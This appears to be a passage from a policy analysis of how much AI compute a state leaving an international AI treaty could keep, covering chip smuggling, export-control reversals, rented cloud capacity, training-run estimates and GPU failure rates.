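Seizures have been tiny compared with the trade gap. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reported that customs officers took 72 servers worth about US$13 million in June 2026 (the headline is in Singapore dollars). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported a second seizure in October. Together, the two shipments were worth less than 1% of the gap. In September 2026, the investigative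 group C4ADS (2026) found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries.

Epoch AI estimates that resold chips usually cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that by the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times its price a year earlier. At that price, 100,000 H100e would cost over $11 billion. China or a rich oil exporter could afford that, but most states would struggle to.

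Smuggling also took time to build up. Epoch AI notes that CNAS judged it to be fairly limited in late 2023, a year after the first controls. The amount of computing power smuggled tripled between 2024 and 2025. Much of that growth came from better chips. The number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds, but many of the later ones were Nvidia Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s. Unless a treaty also stops chip designs from improving, the same number of smuggled chips will provide more computing power each year.

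Chip components can leak too. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Huawei's AI chip production in 2024 and 2025 depended on a reserve of processor dies from TSMC, even though TSMC was barred from supplying Huawei. With HBM, stockpiling probably mattered more than smuggling, because Chinese buyers had months of warning before the American ban of December 2024. There is much less public evidence about HBM leakage since then than about leakage of finished chips.

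### Would the suppliers hold together?

A change of policy can release far more chips than smugglers can carry. In December 2025, after a summit with President Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, which the United States had banned until then. The decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the US government also gained, through a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The United States eased its licensing policy in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies.

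Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by November. An H200 counts as one H100e, so this one reversal brought nearly as much computing power to Hong Kong as Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered to China in two years. The 600,000 figure may be too high. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of these sales in the quarter that ended in October, or fewer than 100,000 chips at around $25,000 each. The rest would have to come from earlier quarters.

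Beijing held up most of the chips in Hong Kong because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. It let several of the largest companies import only about 10,000 chips each. Hong Kong doesn't have the electricity to run the chips still there, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China and had no current plans to resume, but did not explain why. A government in a breakout sprint is unlikely to turn such chips away, so an analyst shouldn't count on the buyer's reluctance to limit the damage.

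The commercial pressure behind the reversal would also exist under a treaty, though it would be weaker for HBM, which is already sold out. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, has said the board accepts that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) suggests that allied countries create their own market for key technologies, so that their companies have enough customers without China. A similar market could help keep suppliers in a treaty coalition if members agreed to pay for it.

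Transit countries also bear costs. Malaysia has required permits for exports of advanced AI chips since 2025 and says it is working with Singapore and the United States against smuggling. Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that bankers had since halted about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres because of possible American restrictions on chip sales to the country. In early 2025 the United States planned to cap the number of chips most countries could import. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) put the allowance at roughly 50,000 H100s per country for the three years to 2027. The chips allegedly missing from Megaspeed's Malaysian sites amount to about twice that. The Trump administration abandoned the caps in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

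### Retaliation through materials

A withdrawing state can also try to make the cutoff too economically damaging to continue. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for cars, weapons and factory machinery, and has repeatedly used this position to push back against export controls.

In December 2024, a day after the United States restricted HBM exports, China banned shipments to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and ammunition. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within two months some carmakers had to pause production. Washington retaliated in late May by restricting sales to China of chip-design software, which China could barely replace. It lifted those restrictions about five weeks later,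 in early July, after Beijing agreed to speed up its rare-earth licences.

China announced much broader rare-earth controls that October. After Trump and Xi met at the end of the month, China suspended the controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to thousands of subsidiaries. China put similar pressure on the Netherlands after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based there, in September 2025. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, European carmakers began to run short of basic chips, and the Dutch suspended the takeover order in November.

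These disputes were mostly about trade, and governments that feared for their survival might put up with idle car factories for longer. But the car factories stopped within weeks, while a chip cutoff might take years to have its full effect, so the coalition would suffer first. It could prepare by stockpiling rare earths and magnets before anyone withdrew. Few states other than China could retaliate on this scale.

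### Do controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Some critics argue that a country cut off from foreign chips learns to make its own. Huawei's return to high-end phones with a processor made by SMIC is their best example. Export controls also guaranteed Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's capacity would soon no longer limit Huawei's AI chip production.

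But China was pursuing self-sufficiency before the controls began. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made domestic chips a goal of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. It also kept going when the controls loosened. In mid-2026, officials told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should favour Chinese processors for running their models, according to a report by The Information cited by AsiaOne. If Beijing restricts foreign chips even when Washington offers them, selling China more is unlikely to end its pursuit of self-sufficiency.

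The results so far are also modest. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that controls on equipment have left SMIC stuck with an older manufacturing process, and projects that Huawei's output will shrink relative to Nvidia's, even on generous assumptions. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, and around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* points out that Chinese developers still wanted Nvidia's chips when they could get them. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the rules still allow.

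Much of the disagreement is about which products the controls cover and what time period is considered. A ban on chips gives a country a reason to make its own, and a ban on chipmaking machines makes that harder. Over ten or fifteen years, the incentive may well outweigh the difficulty. But a breakout sprint would probably last only a few years, and a chip factory started after the cutoff would contribute little in that time. The objection is stronger before any state leaves, because limits on chip sales might prompt members to build their own industries as insurance.

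### Low, middle and high leakage

For a forecast, it helps to express leakage as the computing power that arrives each year divided by the state's stock at the cutoff. China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, if Epoch AI's median is right. Around 480,000 of these were smuggled in that year, so China can't have started the year with more than about 1.5 million, and smuggling alone added at least 32% to its stock. This is a reasonable high assumption, because China is a rich country with long-established trade routes and the cutoff was incomplete.

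| Leakage | Added each year, as share of stock at cutoff | For a state with 1 million H100e | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 20,000 | Two cases of about 10,000 H100e, the size of one in Epoch AI's list |
| Middle | 10% | 100,000 | One scheme a little smaller than the alleged Megaspeed diversion |
| High | 35% | 350,000 | China in 2025 |

The low and middle rows are judgements. One way to choose between them is to estimate how many large schemes the coalition would miss in a year. For a much smaller or larger state, the last two columns are a better guide than the percentages, since the size of a smuggling ring doesn't depend on how many chips its customer has. Smuggling should probably be lower in the first year than in later ones, unless the state set up its supply routes before it left.

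Most of the differences between a treaty cutoff and today's controls would reduce leakage. More states would take part. If China were a member and another country withdrew, Chinese and Hong Kong resellers, which have supplied Russia since 2022, would be breaking their own government's rules. Members who believed that a runaway AI could kill everyone would also have a stronger motive to enforce the ban than today's main aim of staying ahead of a competitor.

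Chip tracking might make the most difference. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would already know where large clusters are, so they could notice several thousand missing chips at their next visit. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that servers were reaching China in the spring of 2025, but charges did not come until 2026. A cap on world production would also leave fewer spare chips to divert.

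Other differences would increase leakage. Today a Chinese company that can't get a Blackwell chip can often buy a weaker one legally or rent computing power abroad. A full cutoff would end both options and send more buyers to smugglers. The withdrawing state could also use its intelligence services and treasury to support smuggling, and it could begin diverting chips while still in the treaty.

The middle assumption seems a sensible default for a treaty that includes the main transit countries and tracks chips from the factory. The high assumption would be safer if Malaysia, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates stayed out, or if tracking was required but not enforced. Even then, leakage wouldn't let the state keep pace in an open race. At 35% a year, a state with a million H100e would have about 2 million after three years, ignoring breakdowns, while a rival that started with the same number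 and grew 2.5-fold a year would have more than 15 million.

None of these rates includes a supplier that defects. It is better to model a defection separately, with its own date and quantity of chips. If a member released 600,000 H200s to the state with a million H100e, that would add as much computing power as six years of smuggling at the middle rate.

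## Counting the compute the state would still control

Smuggled chips and defecting suppliers add to whatever the state already has, so the estimate needs a starting number. Published national totals are often too high for this. Some count every chip that a country's developers can use, including rented chips in other countries. Others count chips inside the border that belong to foreign companies. To get from such a total to what the state could put into a sprint, an analyst has to:

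1. count the chips on the state's territory, whoever owns them;
2. subtract those that foreign owners or operators would shut down;
3. subtract capacity rented abroad, if the published total includes it;
4. subtract chips that have no electricity or no fast network;
5. subtract what hospitals, banks, the armed forces and other essential services need.

### World and national totals

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running, assuming installation takes three months. If it took six months, the figure would be 12 million. World capacity has kept growing since. If it grew 2.5-fold in 2026, in line with recent deliveries, the 20 million would become 50 million by the end of the year. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth since 2022 higher, at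 about 3.3-fold a year, which would give 66 million. The lower figure is probably closer, because the faster rate includes a surge in sales in 2023.

In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Customs records suit this purpose because Taiwan packages almost all advanced AI chips, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The American share of new compute was 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the same report. China has 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only 10% of the computing power, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

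Other estimates of the American share are very close. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts it at roughly 75%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers only large machines, also gives roughly 75%, with 15% for China.

Epoch AI's shares leave about 18% for all other countries combined. If the world had about 32 million H100e in mid-2026, which is again an extrapolation, the United States had about 23 million, China a little over 3 million and everyone else fewer than 6 million.

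### Who owns the chips, and where they are

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which seems to contradict the 10% figure.

Most of the difference comes from what each number covers. The 5% consists of Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China bought legally. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips would add about 3%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts about another 200,000 H100e, or 1%, sold by Alibaba, Cambricon, Baidu and other Chinese designers. Together, these come to a little over 9%. The customs figure also runs into 2026 and should include chips that foreign companies keep in China, so a small remaining gap isn't surprising.

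The match may be partly luck. By Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips could add 1.5% to 8%, and they appear in customs records only if someone declares them on arrival. Still, 10% is the better starting point for a sprint, because a smuggled chip can train a model as well as a legal one.

ChinaTalk added up the computing power available to Chinese developers source by source:

| Source | Median (H100e) | Range (H100e) | Left after a cutoff? |
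|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Yes |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Yes |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Yes |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | No |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | About 1.8 million |

China would lose more than a third of its usable computing power if foreign providers closed its accounts. The 1.8 million H100e left on Chinese soil would roughly match the 1.7 million that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025. That is small for a country of China's size, but OpenAI was working at the frontier a year earlier with about 400,000.

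A second ChinaTalk writer worked backwards from the chips needed to train and run China's models and also arrived at 2.8 million, before the two writers compared notes. But ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right to within a factor of ten. For comparison, a reader's comment under the article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025 (one petaFLOP is 10^15 operations). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the speech meant 16-bit arithmetic, which is fairly close to ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China, but only half as many if it meant 8-bit.

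The smuggled share could be well above ChinaTalk's median. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis has data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. OpenAI's data centres had about 0.9 million H100e per gigawatt at the end of 2025. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.3 million H100e.

A cluster can be located in one country, owned by a company from a second and used by a company from a third. In Johor, Malaysia, the American company Oracle provides a large cluster to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. If China left a treaty, ByteDance would lose the cluster as soon as Oracle closed its account. If Malaysia left, the chips would be in its territory, but Oracle would try to disable them before the government could use them. If the United States left, Malaysia could cut power to the cluster.

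No government has seized a frontier data centre, so it is hard to judge what Malaysia would get in the second case. Oracle could delete its software and revoke passwords from abroad within minutes, but the chips would still work. Local engineers could probably get ordinary Nvidia servers running again within weeks, since many companies know how to operate them. Google's TPUs would be much harder to restart, because they depend on software and networks that Google builds for its own use. TPUs make up almost 4 million of Google's roughly 5 million H100e. For the first few months, an analyst might count half of any seized Nvidia chips and none of the TPUs.

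### Computing power rented abroad

ChinaTalk's figure for chips rented abroad is the least certain of its estimates. ChinaTalk ran a simulation that drew the size of each known or reported cluster from a range, then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. The clusters that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba use in Southeast Asia contribute the most to the figure. The four big American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

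ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers could use this capacity for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel between China and the overseas sites. Another reader objected that distance shouldn't matter much. This seems right, because the heavy traffic during training runs between chips at the same site, and the developer only has to send in data and collect the finished model. The US government also says that Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, rented time on foreign clouds to help train them (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). The estimate of what a state could lose should therefore include rented chips.

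The United States began to close this route on 19 November 2026, when its licensing rule for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies took effect. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. The rule also covers data centres that serve companies from Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Morrison Foerster.

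The rule applies once a data centre gives such customers more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's TPP is about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That is a small number for a frontier developer, but the threshold is too high for a treaty because 760 H100s at 30% utilisation would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit proposed by Scher and colleagues in just over seven weeks. The rule counts data centres that are networked to work together as one, but a developer might still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites.

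The rule also works more slowly than closing an account. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, and those that continue without one risk "future export restrictions". That threat would do little to deter a provider with no plans to buy more American chips. The bureau's guidance earlier in the year was even more lenient. It allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using and servicing chips they already had, according to Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm.

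If a treaty coalition copied the 90-day allowance, a state renting a million H100e could perform about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP before losing access. That is more than four times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest known training run, although the rented chips would be spread over many sites. The coalition would do better to order providers to close the state's accounts immediately.

Moonshot is an example of how losing rented chips could slow a single developer. It rents the computing power it uses to train its models and prefers overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). In the week the rule came out, it scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months.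 It expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

If the time between models depends mainly on computing power, a doubling of that time implies that Moonshot gets about half of its computing power from abroad. China as a whole would lose less, 36% on ChinaTalk's medians, so the same work would take about 1.6 times as long.

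Moonshot's forecast is probably too pessimistic for a state in a sprint, because a government could give the company chips that now belong to Alibaba or Tencent. Moonshot has also looked for replacements itself, asking about data centres in Europe mainly to run its models but also to train them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Bloomberg obtained documents that show Moonshot renting 32 servers with banned Nvidia B300 chips inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*).

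Other customers could also rent the chips a state stops renting. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia are already approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. In an open race, a rival could rent those chips, so the gap would grow by more than the state's own loss.

### Losing foreign models

A withdrawing state would also lose access to foreign AI models, which its engineers may use to write code and analyse experiments. Its developers may also use them for distillation, training a model on answers generated by a more capable one. Distillation takes far fewer resources than discovering everything through their own experiments.

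Z.AI, another Chinese developer, planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), in November 2026. A person familiar with the matter told reporters that Z.AI missed that date partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, and that the new limits on rented chips could push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the two restrictions tightening at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of any delay comes from the chips.

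Developers can adapt to some extent. That month Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which starts from an older 750-billion-parameter model. According to the company, changes to the design make it as capable as models of two to three trillion parameters.

Because this loss doesn't convert into H100e, an analyst could treat it as slower improvement on the same chips, starting on the day the accounts close. The slowdown would be smaller for a state with good models of its own. Any state could reduce the slowdown by downloading open models and saving large numbers of foreign models' answers before leaving, though both would gradually go out of date.

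### Power, networks and essential services

Chips awaiting installation go into service within a few months, so the analyst should subtract only those that the state can't power or connect.

Less efficient chips make electricity a tighter limit. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile based largely on satellite images. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, compared with about 1.1 kilowatts of capacity per H100e in OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025. A state that replaced its Nvidia chips with Huawei's would therefore need roughly twice the electricity for the same computing power.

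Essential services might need less compute than one would expect, because much of the world's AI compute does work that a government could interrupt. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest served cloud customers, smaller developers and jobs such as choosing posts and adverts for social media feeds. Outside estimates suggest that those feeds used about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025.

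Suppose that frontier development normally gets 40% of a state's chips and the government raises this to 80%. This would double the state's frontier computing power without new chips, a gain that would otherwise take about nine months at the recent pace of world deliveries. Some companies would lose their cloud service and complain. It seems reasonable to assume that a determined government would keep back only 20% for essential services, but no government has tried this.

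For China, the count starts at 2.8 million H100e. Removing rented capacity leaves 1.8 million. Foreign companies probably own few of the AI chips inside China, so the second step changes little. If another 10% lacked power or a fast network and essential services kept 20% of the remainder, about 1.3 million would be available for a sprint. Using the low end of ChinaTalk's range for every source would give 0.8 million, and using the high end would give 2.2 million.

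### Why a total is not a cluster

A large training run needs its chips close together because they constantly exchange results. China's 1.3 million H100e would be spread across many companies and cities, so the size of its largest site matters as well as the total. Horinger is one of China's bigger AI sites, but it has only about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI. That implies Colossus 2 has about 1.16 million H100e, nearly as much as China's sprint total.

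Horinger also shows how long it takes to assemble a cluster. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023. The first AI building was running by June 2025 with 19,000 H100e, and the site reached 81,000 in August 2026. Epoch AI expects 104,000 by the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. Epoch dates each step from details such as moving fans on the cooling towers and cars parked outside. A government in a hurry could build faster, since the quickest frontier data centre took about four months. But if it had to gather scattered chips into a new building, it would still lose part of its first year.

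Smuggled chips may be especially hard to combine. They arrive in batches through many sellers, and ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia wouldn't service a cluster made from them. Domestic chips come in larger batches, but Epoch AI calls their software bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese company Meituan, which says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. If those were Huawei's 910C chips, the cluster had about 38,000 H100e, half as much as Horinger.

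Scattered chips are still useful, because small experiments and answering users' questions don't need fast links between cities. A state could move all such work to its smaller sites and reserve its biggest cluster for the main run. Developers can also split one run between sites, but the slower connections usually leave chips idle. An analyst should therefore record both the state's total compute and the compute in its largest cluster, and treat the total as the upper limit for a single run.

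### From chips to training runs

Suppose a state has a million H100s in one place and uses them for 100 days at 40% utilisation. An H100 performs at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds, so:

1,000,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP

That is about seven times Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26. The same calculation for other groups of chips gives:

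| Chips, running for 100 days at 40% | H100e | FLOP | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US rule's threshold for rented chips | 760 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 0.5% |
| Horinger in August 2026 | 81,000 | 2.8 × 10^26 | Just over half |
| One million H100s | 1 million | 3.4 × 10^27 | 7 times |
| Colossus 2 | 1.16 million | 4.0 × 10^27 | 8 times |
| China's whole sprint total, if it worked as one cluster | 1.3 million | 4.4 × 10^27 | 9 times |

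Forty per cent utilisation is optimistic because it is above Denain and Wu's range. At 15%, the bottom of that range, the million H100s would perform 1.3 × 10^27 operations. Huawei's chips could well be at the lower end because of their software. However, a developer can get up to twice as many operations from the same H100s by training in 8-bit arithmetic.

Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and leading developers now rarely reveal the size of their training runs. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would have reached about 5 × 10^27 by the end of 2026, somewhat more than the million H100s could do in 100 days. Without a treaty limit, a state with a million H100s would therefore be slightly behind the leaders on the day of the cutoff. But if its rivals were keeping to a treaty limit of 10^24, its first run could be 3,400 times as large as the largest run they were allowed.

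## Estimating how fast the installed chips fail

A state with a million H100s on the day of the cutoff will have fewer working ones each year, because some will break and Nvidia won't replace them. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely, partly because people use "chip life" to mean how long a chip works, how long its owner counts it as an asset in its accounts, or how long it stays competitive with newer chips.

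A December 2025 article on SpaceDaily conflated all three. It reported that AI chips lose 85 to 90% of their market value within three to four years, and that 9% a year failed in a Meta study. It also reported that the investor Michael Burry and Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology policy researcher at Princeton, thought two or three years was a realistic lifespan. Only the 9% figure measures chip failures, and even that figure is misleading.

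### Accounting life and competitive life

Companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected life, which accountants call depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip with a four-year life, which adds $10,000 a year to expenses. Assuming an eight-year life would halve that. Burry thinks the big technology companies assume lives that are too long and estimates they will understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) finds the companies' assumptions reasonable.

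That dispute is about profits and offers little evidence of how often chips break down. Amazon cut the assumed life of its data-centre equipment from six years to five because AI technology was changing faster, according to Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site. Yet the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020 (Goedecke, *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*).

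A chip's competitive life is easier to measure. Epoch AI looked at how long after a chip's release developers still used it to train one of the ten largest models of the day. For five designs, starting with Nvidia's V100, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that companies retire older chips partly because a data centre short of electricity can earn more by using its power for newer, more efficient ones. A withdrawing state would have few newer chips to power, so it would have much less reason to retire the old ones.

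Scher and colleagues write that the lifecycle of AI chips is "typically only a few years". This fits Epoch AI's figures if it refers to commercial use at the frontier, but it is a poor guide to when chips stop working. Goedecke traced a popular version of the claim, "three years at most", to an anonymous social media post quoting an unnamed Google architect, probably from a paid interview. Belfield's argument that chips are hard to stockpile is also about how long chips stay competitive, not when they break down.

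The distinction matters for the production cap that Scher and colleagues propose. Suppose the cap let members replace a sixth of their chips each year, in line with a six-year accounting life, but only 3% failed each year. Their stocks would grow by nearly 14% a year, unless they had to hand in an old chip for each new one.

### What Meta's 9% counts

The 9% comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on training its Llama 3 models. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s for the largest one and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Engineers attributed 148 to faulty GPUs (the type of AI chip Nvidia makes) and 72 to the HBM beside them. Most of the rest came from software bugs, network faults and unplanned maintenance. Scaling the GPU and memory faults up to a year gives:

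(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9%

*How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) explains that the 9% figure is a rate of interruptions, and that most GPU memory errors need only a software repair and a restart. One bad chip can also interrupt a run several times before anyone removes it. The 9% is therefore better read as an upper estimate of the share of chips lost each year in a well-run data centre.

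*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the memory repair works. Each chip has spare rows of memory. When a row goes bad, the chip substitutes a spare, and the repair fails only when the spares for that part of the memory run out. Engineers replace GPUs that keep reporting this failure. Other faults are less serious than they sound. According to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), the standard response when a GPU vanishes from its server's internal connections is to reboot the server, and a faulty link between GPUs usually calls for a reset.

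Newer data from Meta give a lower rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job on about 32,000 GPUs, and attributes 23% of them to HBM and 7% to faulty GPU computation. With eight GPUs to a server, those two causes together come to about 3% per GPU per year. Part of the improvement came from aggressively removing misbehaving GPUs, though, so a low interruption rate can leave out chips that operators have already removed.

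Lablup, a South Korean company, recorded 17 failures in 55 days on 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs, a rate of 22 failures per 100 GPUs per year. But the sample is small, and the 17 failures include servers that stopped responding and machines that merely ran slowly.

### How many chips are lost for good

Counts of replaced chips are better evidence, but there are few of them. Zeoli gives figures for Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, where engineers replaced six GPUs in total. The annual replacement rate was 0.36% for its A100s and 0.82% for its H100s. The H100 rate is based on two replacements in under five months, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%.

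Old chips can also be reliable. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo et al., 2026) describes a cluster of 128 used V100s that ran for a year. A V100 cost about $10,000 new and $60 by March 2026. Resets fixed 50 of the cluster's 58 incidents, and the other eight required replacing five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. The researchers had stress-tested the GPUs and discarded weak ones beforehand, so a typical batch would do worse. They also used the cluster to run models, which is less demanding than training them.

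The worst case is Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to 2019. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) links Titan's two main types of GPU failure to bad resistors on the circuit boards. By early 2017 the laboratory had replaced about 8,500 GPUs, some of them as a precaution. It couldn't replace them all because Nvidia no longer made the part. If each replacement had been a permanent loss, Titan would have lost about 13% of its GPUs a year.

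| Fleet | What the figure counts | Per 100 GPUs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 16,384 H100s | Interruptions from GPU and memory faults | 9 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions from GPU and memory faults | 3 |
| Lablup, 504 B200s | All recorded failures | 22 |
| Delta, A100s | Replaced GPUs | 0.4 |
| Delta, H100s | Replaced GPUs | 0.8 |
| Cao and colleagues, 128 used V100s | Replaced GPUs | 0.8 |
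| Titan | Replaced GPUs, including precautionary ones | 13 |

All these operators could get parts, and most could call the manufacturer. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month at IBM's AI clusters, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If those rates apply to whole servers, 22% to 46% of the servers would be out of service after a year without repairs. In a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators described in *SIGMA* (2025), repair times depended mainly on when outside technicians could service the chips. A cutoff would stop visits from foreign technicians, so the state's own repair skills could matter more than the reliability of the chips.

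### The attrition formula

If a fraction *f* of the remaining chips fails beyond repair each year, the number left after *t* years is:

remaining stock = initial stock × (1 − f)^t

For a state that starts with one million H100e and gets no new chips:

| Yearly loss | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 970,000 | 913,000 | 859,000 | 737,000 | 23 years |
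| 9% | 910,000 | 754,000 | 624,000 | 389,000 | 7.3 years |
| 15% | 850,000 | 614,000 | 444,000 | 197,000 | 4.3 years |

Three per cent seems a reasonable default for a state with experienced engineers and a good supply of ordinary parts. It is well above the replacement rates at Delta, which leaves some room for harder use and lost vendor support. Nine per cent is a cautious assumption, and 15% allows for a hidden defect like Titan's or for poor maintenance.

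The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but hardware failures typically follow a "bathtub" curve, according to *AIReSim* (2026). They are common when machines are new, then rarer, then common again as the machines age. Titan's best-cooled GPUs followed the later part of that pattern. Goedecke reads the published survival curves as showing over 95% still working after three years. After six years, survival ranged from over 90% in the coolest positions to a little over 60% in the warmest. In the warmest positions, losses between years three and six could have been around 14% a year. For a forecast beyond about three years, it would be safer to raise *f* over time.

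Smuggling can offset much of the loss from chip failures. At the middle leakage rate assumed earlier, a state with a million H100e receives 100,000 a year. That slightly exceeds the 90,000 it would lose in the first year at a 9% annual failure rate, so its stock would stay roughly level. At the low leakage rate of 20,000 a year, the stock would shrink even if only 3% of chips failed each year.

### Parts that can fail before the chips

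An AI chip is useless without power, cooling, storage and a network. In the used-V100 cluster, only one of the eight parts that needed replacing was a GPU. In a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs, 41% of fault reports concerned hardware, 46% software and 13% the building or its environment, according to *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026).

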